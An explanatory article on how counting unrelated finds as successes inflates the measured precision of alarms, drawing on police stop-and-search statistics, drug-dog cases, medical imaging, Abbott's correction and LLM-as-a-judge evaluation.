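# When false alarms look like successes because something else was found

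## What is counted when an alarm leads to a search?

A monitoring system picks a few cases out of many for someone to look at. Police officers stop pedestrians, airport scanners flag bags, insurers' software refers claims to investigators, and some AI developers use one model to watch another. An alarm is a flag raised on a stated suspicion, and its target is the thing suspected, such as a gun, a false claim or a data leak. People who follow up an alarm often find something other than the target, which doctors call an incidental finding. Incidental findings can be valuable, but they cause trouble when someone evaluating the alarm counts them as proof that it was right.

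In an invented case, an officer hears that a man in a grey jacket outside a station has a gun. The officer stops a man who fits the description, searches him, and finds a small bag of cannabis but no gun. The officer ticks the box for "positive" on the form. At the end of the year, an analyst adds up the ticks and counts this search as evidence that searches for guns work.

### From the suspicion to the statistic

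A case begins with a suspicion (this man has a gun), which leads to an alarm (the stop), an investigation (the search) and a finding (cannabis). Someone then records a verdict on the case, called its label. An analyst calculates a published rate from many labels. In the last step, retraining, officers or software adjust to whatever earned a good label before.

Everyone involved in the search knows it is for a gun. But when the officer finds cannabis and records the result only as "positive", the record omits what the search was for. An analyst who later receives ten thousand positive results cannot tell which of them were guns.

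A Police Scotland spokesman confirmed to the Sunday Herald that officers who searched for a knife and found only drugs would record a weapons search with a positive result. In its first year, the force counted 5,218 positive searches for offensive weapons but only 3,712 detections of weapons, so at least about 29% of the "positive" searches had found something other than a weapon. This figure assumes that every detection came from one of these searches, so the true share is higher if police found some of the weapons in other ways.

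The Scottish database kept the reason for each search but not the item found. *Stop and Search Powers* (2013), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC, compared the search forms of all 43 forces in England and Wales. Nine forces' forms had no place to record what officers were searching for, and 18 had no place to record whether they found a stolen or prohibited item. In 36 forces, officers could not record whether the item they found was the one they had been looking for. The check needs both facts about the same search, so either omission makes it impossible.

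Police Scotland's *National Stop and Search Database* (2026) now gives both the reason for each search and the items that officers found. Between April and December 2025, officers made 76 searches under firearms law, of which 20 were positive. They found firearms in 14 and drugs in six, and some searches produced more than one kind of item. However, "positive" still covers any incriminating or harmful item, and the Scottish Police Authority's *Stop and Search Activity 2024/25* (2025) gives a single headline positive rate of 24.6% for all 40,162 searches that year.

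A figure of this kind is an any-finding rate, the share of investigated alarms that turn up anything at all. Police forces often publish it under a name that suggests something narrower. In August 2026 London's Metropolitan Police announced a record "find rate" of 36% for July in *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons*, counting finds of weapons, drugs or "other evidence of offending". The inspectorate, now HMICFRS, uses the same term for the rate at which officers find what they are searching for. The two rates match only if officers never find anything unexpected. The campaign group StopWatch complained in *A critique of new 'highs' in Met stop-search figures* (2026) that the force had not explained what the other evidence was. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot convert one figure into the other.

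Retraining can also involve people instead of software. In the London borough of Brent, Metropolitan Police commanders picked the 12 officers with the best positive outcome rates and had them coach less experienced colleagues on patrol, a practice HMIC described with approval. If unrelated finds count as positive outcomes, those officers may be good at finding what they suspect or at choosing people who tend to have something on them.

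### One hundred alarms

Suppose officers in a city raise 100 alarms about guns in a month, search everyone they stop, and record the results on a form with one box for success.

| What happens | Alarms | Is there a gun? | Does the officer tick "positive"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers find a gun, and the signal led them to it | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Officers find a gun, but the signal had nothing to do with it | 2 | Yes | Yes |
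| Officers find something else and no gun | 19 | No | Yes |
| Officers find nothing, but arrest the person for resisting the search | 3 | No | Yes |
| Officers find something else and cannot rule out a gun | 3 | Unknown | Yes |
| Officers find nothing and rule out a gun | 65 | No | No |

The officers tick the box for 35 of the 100 investigated alarms, so the any-finding rate is 35%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, but the dispute is over what "correct" means. A safer term is target precision, the share of investigated alarms in which the target itself is present. Here that is 10%, and it could be as high as 13% if all three doubtful cases involved a gun.

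A false positive is an alarm about a target that is absent. The table has 87 of them, including the man with the cannabis, even though the officer found the drug on him. The label applies only to the alarm, and a search that clears somebody can still be worth making. HMIC counted it as a valid outcome when a quick search removed a suspicion and spared the person an arrest, but warned that a high share of such searches could mean officers were acting on weak grounds.

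The two remaining measures depend on facts about people whom nobody stopped. If 10,000 people passed through the city's streets that month and 40 of them carried a gun, the base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the target is present, was 0.4%. Recall is the share of all targets that the alarms caught, which here is 10 guns out of 40, or 25%. A low base rate lowers precision. These officers found guns 25 times as often as they would have by stopping people at random, even though they were wrong about guns in at least 87 cases out of 100.

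The base rate is easy to confuse with the background rate, which is the share of randomly chosen cases in which the same investigation would find anything, whether or not it is what the alarm was meant to detect. In a city where few people carry guns and many carry a little cannabis, the base rate for guns is close to zero, but the background rate may be large. An alarm unrelated to guns would still be credited with regular successes, because the searches would turn up cannabis.

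A department cannot calculate recall from its own alarms, because they don't include the misses. The US Supreme Court described this problem in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. It observed that if a dog on patrol fails to react to a car with drugs inside, the officer will not search the car, and the mistake will usually go unnoticed.

### Five results behind one tick

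The first five rows of the table all end in the same tick, and they are quite different events.

In the simplest case, a signal leads investigators to the thing it indicates. HMIC describes officers at a motorway collision who smelled cannabis in one of the vehicles, searched it, and found a large quantity of the drug in bags and suitcases.

In a chance detection, the target is present but something unrelated to it set off the alarm, and the record looks the same as for a real detection. The Florida courts worried about handlers who cue their dogs, knowingly or not. If a handler slows down beside a car, the dog may react to the handler without smelling anything, and the boot may happen to contain heroin. The search then counts as a success for the dog, which will be just as confident beside the next car. Target precision includes chance detections, so separating them out requires investigating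 why the alarm went off.

Other findings are strictly incidental, such as drugs found during a search for a knife. A routine computer check during a stop may also show that the person is already wanted for another offence, and HMIC noted that the statistics included the resulting arrest along with other arrests.

Sometimes a person with nothing illegal on them gets angry at being searched, and officers arrest them for disorderly behaviour. HMIC called this a "police-generated arrest" and listed it among the ways stop and search fails the public. Such an arrest is an odd thing to count in favour of an alarm, since without the alarm there would have been no offence. Yet the inspectors found that managers in 30 of the 43 forces monitored only one outcome, the percentage of searches that ended in arrest. The inspectors could not say how many of those arrests had nothing to do with the grounds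 for the search.

In the last kind of case, such as *Florida v. Harris*, nobody can establish that the target was absent. In 2006 a sheriff's officer, William Wheetley, walked his dog Aldo around Clayton Harris's truck, and Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the five drugs that Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Some time later he stopped the same truck and Aldo signalled at the same door, but this time the search produced nothing of interest. Wheetley said Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the door handle. That may well be right, as Harris had admitted to using the drug every few days. The US Supreme Court added that drugs may also be too well hidden, or too small in quantity, for an officer to find. An empty search is therefore weak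 evidence that the dog was wrong. However, the same explanations could be given for every empty search, including those after a real mistake.

Wheetley kept field records only of the alerts that led to arrests. Under that rule, Aldo's file would include the first search of the truck but not the second, although neither search found a drug that Aldo could recognise.

The Court ruled unanimously for the state. It preferred controlled tests to field records because the people who design such a test know where the drugs are. It also said in a footnote that a well-trained dog's alert makes it fairly probable that officers will find drugs *or* evidence of a drug crime, "like the precursor chemicals in Harris's truck". That wider target is fair for deciding whether Wheetley had good enough reason to search, but it is far too generous for measuring the dog's accuracy, because Aldo had not been trained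 to find pseudoephedrine. Anyone who can redefine the target after the search can count many false alarms as hits.

Classifying a search by what officers did next can also make a correct suspicion look like a false alarm. According to the Home Office's *User guide to police powers and procedures*, which explains the official statistics for England and Wales, "no further action" sometimes covers a search in which the officer found the suspected item. The person may have had a lawful reason to carry it, or may have been a child carrying it for an adult, in which case the police treat the child as a witness.

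### Why the single box survives

Short search forms have real advantages. Frontline staff told HMIC that longer forms were unwieldy under stress or in bad weather, and that some searches went unrecorded, or did not happen, as a result. In April 2011 a change in the law ended the duty to record whether officers had found a stolen or prohibited item and what it was. Such cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, but HMIC concluded that forces had stopped collecting some of the data they needed to judge whether the grounds for a search were any good.

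Performance targets give managers a further reason to keep counting unrelated finds as successes. Police Scotland had a target that 20% of searches should be positive, and staff told the Scottish inspectorate, HMICS (2015), that "performance is driving negative behaviours". Officers also recorded every seizure of alcohol as a positive search, even when they had searched nobody. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that supervisors in some areas urged their teams to be more "proactive", which officers took as a request for more searches. HMICS did not attribute the recording rules to the target, but a force that must reach 20% has little to gain from a form that excludes unrelated finds. HMICS recommended that the force drop the target and report the items officers recover.

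Programmes also need results to show their funders. After the attacks of September 2001, American states and cities set up fusion centers, offices where police and federal agencies pool intelligence, with counter-terrorism as a central purpose. Department of Homeland Security officials credited the centers with helping to uncover terrorist plans. A Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of the centers' reporting and "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). NBC Bay Area reported that many of the department's "success stories" were about car thefts and drug activity. Catching car thieves is useful, but it doesn't show whether the centers can detect terrorists. The former head of the department's reporting branch told the subcommittee that a few officers were looking for things to report "so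 they could wave their flag", according to the Senate report as quoted in emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer*.

The US Border Patrol's immigration checkpoints show how far a pooled count could mislead. According to *Border Patrol*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, agents at the checkpoints apprehended potentially removable people in about 17,500 events and seized drugs in about 17,970 between fiscal years 2016 and 2020. Of the drug seizures, 91% involved only US citizens. The Border Patrol lists the two separately, but if it had published one total of "enforcement events", drug seizures would have made up about half of the checkpoints' apparent success.

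A search form needs only a little more detail to show whether what was found relates to the reason for the search. In England and Wales, the Home Office now asks police forces whether each outcome is linked, meaning connected with the reason for the search. If officers look for drugs and find a weapon, the outcome is not linked. Cambridgeshire Constabulary publishes monthly counts in four categories. In one January, it recorded 69 results as article found and linked to the search, 12 as article found but not linked, 0 as article found but link unsure, and 147 as nothing found. The unsure count was zero in all twelve months of that year. The Home Office warns that in many forces, the officers who made the search decide for themselves whether the link exists.

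## How far can unrelated findings inflate a precision estimate?

Cambridgeshire's four categories let readers count the unrelated finds and subtract them. Many published rates don't separate these finds, so outsiders see only the total. Simple algebra shows how far the total can exceed target precision, and what an outsider would need to know to calculate target precision from it.

### The formula

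Let p stand for target precision, so that the remaining alarms, 1 − p, are false. Let u stand for the share of false alarms in which investigators find something else. If investigators never overlook a target, the any-finding rate H is:

H = p + (1 − p)u

A search that turns up both a gun and some cannabis counts once, under p.

Suppose the target is present in 5% of 2,000 alarms, or 100 cases, and investigators find something unrelated in 15% of the 1,900 false alarms, or 285 cases. Counting all 385 finds as successes gives a reported precision of 19.25%, nearly four times the target precision of 5%. About 74% of those successes are incidental finds.

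The precision estimate is inflated most when the target is rare, because there are more false alarms in which something else can turn up. The table keeps u at 15%.

| Target precision | Any-finding rate | Inflation | Incidental share of "hits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.85% | 15.9 times | 94% |
| 5% | 19.25% | 3.9 times | 74% |
| 20% | 32% | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1.2 times | 13% |

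Police Scotland's firearms searches in 2025 are a real example of milder inflation. Officers found firearms in 14 of the 76 searches (p was about 18%) and something else in six of the remaining 62 (u was about 10%). The positive rate was therefore 26%, or 1.4 times the target precision.

If H is known but u is not, p could be anywhere from zero to H. A monitor whose alarms were all false would also have an any-finding rate of 19.25% if 19.25% of the searches turned up something unrelated.

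### Useless alarms and reversed rankings

Suppose that 1% of the people in a city are carrying the target, and that searching the others would turn up something unrelated 15% of the time. If any find counts as a success, software that picks people at random will have a measured precision of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or 15.85%, which is the city's background rate.

The alarm with a target precision of 5% finds the target five times as often as random selection does, but its any-finding rate of 19.25% is only about 1.2 times the random rate. Counting unrelated findings as successes makes both methods seem fairly accurate and hides most of the difference between them.

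Unrelated findings can also make the worse of two monitors look better. Monitor A has a target precision of 10% and finds something unrelated in 5% of its false alarms, so its reported precision is 14.5%. Monitor B has a target precision of 4% but finds something unrelated in 20% of its false alarms, so its reported precision is 23.2%. A manager who keeps the monitor with the higher "hit rate" will keep B and get 4 real detections per hundred alarms instead of 10. Software retrained on the same score would drift in the same direction.

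A search comes back empty only if the target is absent and nothing else turns up, so the share of empty searches is 1 − H = (1 − p)(1 − u). For A, that is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Although 96% of B's alarms are false, its H exceeds A's once its u passes about 11%.

If both monitors have the same u, their ranking stays the same. Subtracting one formula from the other gives a reported gap of (1 − u) times the real gap. With u at 20% for both, the reported precision would be 28% for A and 23.2% for B, a gap of 4.8 percentage points instead of the real 6. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about AI systems that design drug molecules, derives the same kind of shrinkage for two collections of molecules that a classifier sorts with identical error rates. But there is no particular reason to expect the same u for two monitors that flag different sorts of people.

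### Searching harder

The value of u also depends on how hard investigators look. Suppose an investigation consists of ten independent checks, each with a 3% chance of finding something unrelated. The chance that none of them does is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so u is about 26%.

With target precision fixed at 5%, an investigator will report an any-finding rate of 7.9% after making one check and 30% after making all ten, even though the alarms are identical. The 30% rate is correct only if the checks are independent. Without independence, u for ten checks could range from 3%, if they always caught the same people, to 30%, if they never caught the same person twice.

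Medical imaging allows a fairly clean test because researchers can read the same scans in two ways. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, the radiographers who operate the scanners normally flag anything worrying for a radiologist to confirm. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* compared this routine with having radiologists review every image from the first 1,000 participants. The routine produced potentially serious findings in 18 people, and the full review produced them in 179.

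Of the people with findings in the full review, 21 turned out to have a serious condition, compared with five in the routine review. The other 158 did not have a serious condition, and the share of findings that proved serious fell from 28% to 12%. Using the finding rate as a score would have shown a tenfold improvement, even though the people and scans were the same.

The threshold for calling something a finding also matters. In *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018) pooled 32 studies of 27,643 adults without apparent symptoms. Potentially serious findings appeared on 1.4% of brain scans, 1.3% of chest scans and 1.9% of abdominal scans. If findings in the three regions were independent, a scan of all three would produce at least one in about 4.5% of people. The pooled figure was 3.9%, but its confidence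 interval ran from 0.4% to 27.1%, so the agreement proves little. Including findings of uncertain seriousness raised the pooled figure to 12.8%.

An alarm can raise its own measured precision by making people search harder. An officer who believes somebody has a gun will probably search more thoroughly than one doing a routine check, and will find more cannabis as a result.

### Working backwards

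An analyst who knows both H and u can recover target precision. Multiplying out the formula gives H = p + u − pu. Moving u to the other side leaves H − u = p(1 − u), and so:

p = (H − u) / (1 − u)

With H at 19.25% and u at 15%, this gives 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. That 5% still includes chance detections, which need a separate model.

Entomologists have used the same correction for a century. Some insects in an insecticide trial would have died anyway, so the share found dead overstates the insecticide's effect. *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (Abbott, 1925) proposed adjusting for the deaths among untreated insects. If T is the share that die after treatment and C the share that die without it, the insecticide killed (T − C) / (1 − C) of the insects that would otherwise have lived. Replacing T with H and C with u gives the formula for target precision. An insect that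 the insecticide killed corresponds to a correct alarm, and a background death corresponds to an unrelated find.

The correction also works for earthworms. Nouri-Aiin and Görres (2021), in *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, tested a fungus on an invasive earthworm in greenhouse pots. In their first trial, 72% to 78% of the worms died in the pots with the fungus, and 12% to 22% died in the pots without it. Using Abbott's formula, we can estimate that the fungus killed 64% to 75% of the worms that would otherwise have survived.

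The biostatistician Mindel C. Sheps brought the idea to medicine in 1958. Researchers in medicine, toxicology, psychology and philosophy have rediscovered it several times, according to *Mindel C. Sheps*, a commentary by Huitfeldt (2022). Huitfeldt also describes a simple model in which the correction stays the same across groups. It requires that whatever makes a person susceptible to a treatment be independent of that person's risk without it. For police searches, the equivalent assumption is that people with guns are no more likely than others to carry cannabis, which is doubtful. Defining u only among false alarms avoids this assumption, because u then doesn't depend on people with guns.

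Abbott's formula assumes that nothing hides a real effect, just as the formula for H assumes that investigators never miss a target. A more general version drops that assumption. AI researchers often use one language model to mark another's answers, and such a judge can reject good answers as well as accept bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978. Translated to searches, it is:

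p = (H − u) / (s − u)

Here s is the share of searches that find anything when the target is present. If 15% of those searches find nothing, s is 0.85, and an any-finding rate of 19.25% implies a target precision of 6.1% instead of 5%.

### Where does u come from?

Alarms have no equivalent of the control group in an insecticide trial, which consists of similar insects that nobody sprayed. The formula requires u, the rate of unrelated findings among false alarms, but an analyst who could pick out the false alarms could calculate p directly, without the formula. In practice the analyst has to estimate u from other cases, and the obvious choice is a set of randomly chosen ones.

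Suppose random searches turn up something unrelated 10% of the time, but the true rate among false alarms is 15%. The formula then gives (0.1925 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 10%, which is twice the real target precision of 5%. The two rates can easily differ in this way, because officers may raise more alarms around nightclubs, where more people carry drugs, and may search suspects more thoroughly than people picked at random. Either would make the random rate too low and the precision estimate too high.

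An analyst can also underestimate precision by subtracting the whole background rate, 15.85% in the example above. That rate includes the random people who had the target on them, and subtracting it gives a target precision of 4.0%.

Using the same value of u for every monitor cannot fix a reversed ranking. If the analyst uses A's rate of 5% for both monitors, the corrected precision is 10% for A, which is correct, and 19.2% for B. The correction subtracts the same amount from both any-finding rates and divides both by the same number, so the monitor that was ahead stays ahead and its lead grows.

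Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening with AI judges when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw marks from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

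Giving each model its own error rates removed the confident mistake but made the estimate nearly uninformative. With one of the judges, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with a method that starts from a hand-marked sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's marks only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 13 to 15 points. The equivalent for alarms would be to sample each monitor's own cases and check whether the target was there.

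Entomologists can also discard a bad trial. In *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation*, a test of poisoned baits on mosquitoes, the researchers applied Abbott's correction when between 5% and 20% of the control insects died, and rejected and repeated the test when more than 20% died. A police force cannot repeat a year of searches, and monitor B's u is already at the 20% limit.

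### How errors carry through

Calculus shows how much a small mistake in H or u matters. Differentiating the formula for p with respect to H gives 1 / (1 − u). Differentiating it with respect to u gives −(1 − H) / (1 − u)², which simplifies to −(1 − p) / (1 − u) because 1 − H equals (1 − p)(1 − u). Writing Δ for a small error, the two combine as:

Δp ≈ [ΔH − (1 − p)Δu] / (1 − u)

In the running example, each percentage point by which H is too high adds about 1.2 points to p, and each point by which u is too low adds about 1.1. Because target precision is only 5%, a one-point mistake in u changes the estimate by more than 20% of its value. If target precision were 50%, the same mistake would change it by about 1.2% of its value.

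Unrecorded searches can cause errors in H, because officers may be less inclined to fill in a form when they find nothing. If they record every find but only 90% of their empty searches, the any-finding rate H rises from 19.25% to 20.9%. The formula then gives a target precision of 7.0%, even though u is correct.

Chance variation adds to these mistakes. If H comes from n alarms and u from m comparable cases without the target, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is roughly:

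[H(1 − H)/n + (1 − p)²u(1 − u)/m] / (1 − u)²

Lee and colleagues' variance formula reduces to this one when the judge never rejects a good answer, and Nouri-Aiin and Görres use a formula of the same form for their worms.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 alarms and estimates u from 200 comparable cases. The standard error of p is then about 3.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2% to 11.2%. That range is compatible with a monitor that never finds its target and with one twice as good as the real one. Collecting more alarms would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from u. Even with unlimited alarms, the margin would be about 5.5 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points would take more than 1,500 comparable cases.

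Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, complained that researchers corrected their death rates with Abbott's formula but kept the error estimate from before the correction. They called this invalid and said it exaggerated how reliable the results were. In the example above, the same mistake would give an interval from 2.6% to 7.4%, which looks like solid evidence that the monitor works.

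The same problem arose in a dispute about the coronavirus. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials of the test, 2 of 401 samples without antibodies had come up positive, which suggests a false positive rate of about 0.5%. But with so few samples, the true rate could well be 1.5%, and all 50 positives might then be false. Before any adjustment for the make-up of the sample, Gelman and Carpenter's interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%.

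A blood test's false-positive rate plays the same role in the calculation as u, although a false positive is not an incidental finding. In both cases, if the target is rare, a small uncertainty about the background rate can exceed the rate of the target itself.

When H falls below the estimate of u, the formula gives a negative precision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, set such results to zero. This is sensible for a single figure, since no share can be negative, but it can bias an average across many monitors upward. Among monitors that never find their target, chance will push some estimates above zero and others below it, and replacing the negative ones with zero leaves the group with an average precision above zero. Gelman and Carpenter avoid negative values by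 building the limits of 0 and 1 into their statistical model, so that a weak result appears as a wide range that starts near zero.

### What happens to recall

In the city described earlier, the alarms caught 10 of the 40 guns, a recall of 25%. If an analyst divides all 35 "positive" searches by the 40 guns, the calculated recall is 87.5%. With 50 positive searches it would be 125%, and someone would presumably notice the error because recall can't exceed 100%.

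A less obvious version of the mistake produces a recall that never exceeds 100%. The analyst adds the 35 positive searches to the 30 guns that officers missed, treats the total of 65 as everything there was to find, and reports a recall of 54%. This figure rises towards 100% as officers search more people and find more cannabis, even if they never find another gun.

Cancer screening has a related problem, although the extra findings are real cancers. *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* evaluated a test for hidden blood in stool. Screening found 65 cancers, and another 16 were diagnosed within two years. Dividing 65 by 81 gives a recall of about 80%. But some of the 65 were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, and similar cancers that the test missed would not have been counted. The researchers preferred to compare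 the missed cancers with the number expected without screening, which gave 71.5%. Over one year, the two methods gave about 92% and 82.9%.

The second method works because it does not use the number of finds. For the guns, it would compare the 30 that officers missed with the 40 on the streets and give a recall of 25%, however much cannabis the searches turned up. But it requires an outside estimate of how many targets there were. *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of cancers that screening misses, points out that the rate without screening can be hard to obtain, and that European guidelines recommend the simpler method even though it can overstate recall. A police force would find its estimate even harder to obtain, because it has no equivalent of a cancer registry that later records the people who carried a gun past an officer unnoticed.

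## How often do police searches find what they were for?

For most searches in England and Wales, police officers record whether what they found was connected with their reason for searching. They made 528,582 searches in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). Among searches with complete records, officers found something in 29.3% (the any-finding rate) and something connected with the reason in 23.9%, which is a fair approximation to target precision. The Home Office's *Stop and search, arrests, and mental health detentions, March 2026* (2026) adds another year of data.

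### The linked outcome

In 2014, a year after HMIC reported the gaps in forces' search forms, the government set up the Best Use of Stop and Search scheme. Forces that joined had to record more about the outcome of each search, including whether the outcome was linked to the reason for the search. According to the Home Office user guide, the first data cover the year to March 2016, when forces supplied them voluntarily. By the year to March 2018, every force in England and Wales had joined. The Home Office no longer uses the scheme's name and now publishes the data on whether outcomes were linked to search reasons with its other data on outcomes.

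Each search falls into one of three published categories: an outcome linked to the reason for the search, an outcome not linked to it, or nothing found. An arrest over an unrelated find counts toward the arrest rate but not toward the rate of linked outcomes.

A linked outcome doesn't always mean the officer's suspicion was correct. The published reasons are broad, and "drugs" covers everything from a cannabis joint to a kilogram of heroin. If an officer suspects a man of dealing heroin and finds one joint, the search will probably count as linked because the officer was looking for drugs and found drugs. Finding an object of the right kind by chance also counts as linked, because the record compares the object with the reason for the search but doesn't show whether the officer's evidence had anything to do with the find.

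The published figures could also undercount searches that found what they were for. The Home Office describes the link as being between the outcome and the *first* reason for the search. If an officer suspects both drugs and a knife, enters drugs first, and finds the knife, the search could be counted as not linked.

### Results by search reason

Officers found an object in 151,362 searches, and in 123,114 of them the object was linked to the reason for the search. In the other 28,248, or about 19%, they found something else. Counting every find as a success would therefore give a rate about 1.2 times the rate of linked finds.

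Types of search vary widely around that average. In the table, "going equipped" means carrying tools for theft, and section 60 is a power to search people without individual suspicion in an area where the police expect violence. The share of finds that were unrelated is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Reason for search | Linked find | Unrelated find | Unrelated share of finds | Ended in arrest |
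|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.3% | 3.6% | 11% | 12.6% |
| Stolen property | 25.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 23.2% |
| Firearms | 13.9% | 8.1% | 37% | 22.2% |
| Offensive weapons | 12.1% | 7.6% | 39% | 17.7% |
| Going equipped | 9.7% | 10.5% | 52% | 17.5% |
| Criminal damage | 7.8% | 7.6% | 49% | 9.5% |
| Section 60 | 3.1% | 6.6% | 68% | 3.6% |

The any-finding rate is 1.1 times the linked rate for drug searches, 1.6 times for offensive weapons searches and 3.1 times for section 60 searches. The inflation formula predicts this pattern. Among searches that did not find their target, the share that found something else ranges only from about 5% (drugs) to about 12% (going equipped). The linked rate varies much more, so the distortion is greatest where officers seldom find what they are looking for.

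Drug searches also weigh heavily on the national average because they made up 60.9% of searches under the ordinary powers, which require reasonable suspicion. Without them, the linked rate for those powers would be about 16% instead of 24.1%, and about a third of the finds would be unrelated to the reason for the search. So a force could raise its overall linked rate just by searching more people for drugs and fewer for weapons.

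Section 60 searches differ because the officer doesn't need to suspect the person. The Home Office attributes their low linked rate to this. About two-thirds of the finds had nothing to do with the expected violence. That figure is still useful, because without it a force might cite those finds as evidence that it had chosen the right area.

### Arrests give a different ranking

Before police forces recorded whether a search's outcome was linked to the reason for the search, many managers judged searches by the arrest rate alone. By that measure, searches for firearms look more successful than searches for drugs, with 22.2% ending in arrest compared with 12.6%. But only 13.9% of firearms searches had a linked outcome, compared with 29.3% of drug searches.

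Officers can deal with a small amount of cannabis without arresting anyone, for example through a community resolution, an informal agreement that was the outcome of 8.9% of all searches. The arrest rate therefore misses many drug searches that found their target. For searches for weapons or for going equipped, it overstates how often officers found what they were looking for. Even if officers arrested everyone on whom they made a linked find, about 8 in every 100 firearms searches must have ended in an arrest without one, which is more than a third of the arrests after those searches. The equivalent minimum is about 32% of arrests after searches for offensive weapons and about 45% after searches for going equipped.

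Some of those arrests may still have been closely connected to the original suspicion. If officers stop a robbery suspect who is said to have a gun, they can arrest him for the robbery even if they don't find the gun. An arrest without a linked find shows only that officers did not find the item they suspected.

A search can also lead to police action when officers find nothing. In the year to March 2025, 33.2% of searches ended in an arrest or some other action, but officers found an object in only 29.3%. So at least about 4% of searches led to action without any object being found, and more did if some of the objects led to no action. These searches could include those of people already wanted for another offence or arrested for their behaviour during the search.

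The arrest rate was 17.1% in the years to March 2017 and March 2018. It had fallen to 11.4% by the year to March 2021, and rose to 14.9% four years later. We can't tell from these changes whether officers' suspicions became more or less accurate, because a change in how officers handle small amounts of drugs would also affect the rate.

### Weapons found by other searches

Police forces often defend stop and search by pointing to the weapons it takes off the streets. Officers found an offensive weapon or firearm in 15,955 searches in the year to March 2025, or 3.0% of the total. Of these searches, 9,483 were for offensive weapons and 670 were for firearms. Another 3,650, or 22.9%, were for drugs, and the remaining 2,152 were for other reasons.

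A knife that an officer finds while looking for cannabis is just as dangerous as one found in a search for weapons, so it is reasonable to count such seizures among the benefits of searching. The Metropolitan Police calls stop and search one of its most important tools for removing weapons, and said in August 2026 that searches had helped officers seize at least 3,800 of them in the previous year. But incidental finds are a poor guide to which suspicions were right, and drug searches are an inefficient way to find weapons. Officers found a weapon in 1.1% of drug searches, compared with 12.3% of searches for offensive weapons.

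Police find so many weapons in drug searches because they do so many drug searches. A force that wanted to find more knives would probably do better with extra weapons searches, unless it had already searched most of the people it had good reason to suspect. In that case, the extra searches would rest on weaker evidence, and fewer than one in eight would succeed.

The year before, forces found weapons in 16,066 searches, of which 3,221 (20%) were for drugs, according to StopWatch's *No suspicion, no better off* (2024). The following year, the share from drug searches grew, partly because officers made 8.7% fewer searches for offensive weapons. But weapon finds from drug searches also rose by 13%, while drug searches rose by only 0.5%. Better recording could explain some of this, as the Home Office warns that forces differ in how they record the property they find.

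In London, searches for something else may account for about half of the weapons police find. The London Weekly's *London stop and search study finds Black Londoners disproportionately targeted* reported that the Metropolitan Police made 149,299 searches in 2023 and recovered 3,748 weapons. Of these, 1,860 came from the 19,054 searches for weapons, and 1,888 came from the other 130,245. Searches for weapons produced about one weapon for every 10 searches, and other searches about one for every 69. The totals are somewhat uncertain, because StopWatch cites Metropolitan Police figures that put the weapons seized through stop and search that year at 4,650.

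The announcement of the force's record "find rate" of 36% in July 2026 put the rate and thousands of weapons in the same headline. But the force had also reported more than 27,800 discoveries of illegal drugs in the previous year, about seven for each weapon. StopWatch analysed the force's data for January to May 2026 and found that 58.8% of searches were for drugs, 21.1% for stolen goods and 14.5% for offensive weapons. A rise in the overall find rate could therefore come entirely from finds of drugs and stolen goods.

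"Weapon" is a broad category. Officers found some kind of weapon in 15.7% of firearms searches, but only 13.9% had a linked outcome, possibly because officers sometimes looked for a gun, found a knife and correctly recorded it as unrelated. Someone who counted all weapons together would treat that search as a success.

### How reliable is the link?

The UK's statistics regulator has accredited the Home Office's main stop and search statistics, but the accreditation does not cover the figures on outcomes or on whether they were linked to the reason for the search. The Home Office user guide rates these outcome figures as medium quality. Some forces have not changed their computer systems to record the link fully, and they submit many searches with the link unknown. Officers using mobile devices have sometimes selected several outcomes or contradictory ones. Where forces could not resolve these,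 the Home Office estimated the percentage of linked outcomes.

According to the guide, the unknown cases probably make the published linked rate too low. The bulletin's counts and percentages imply that about 516,000 searches had complete records and roughly 12,600 did not. The true rate would be 23.3% if none of those 12,600 searches had a linked outcome and 25.7% if all of them did. Missing records therefore can't change the national rate much, although they could matter more in a force that has many of them.

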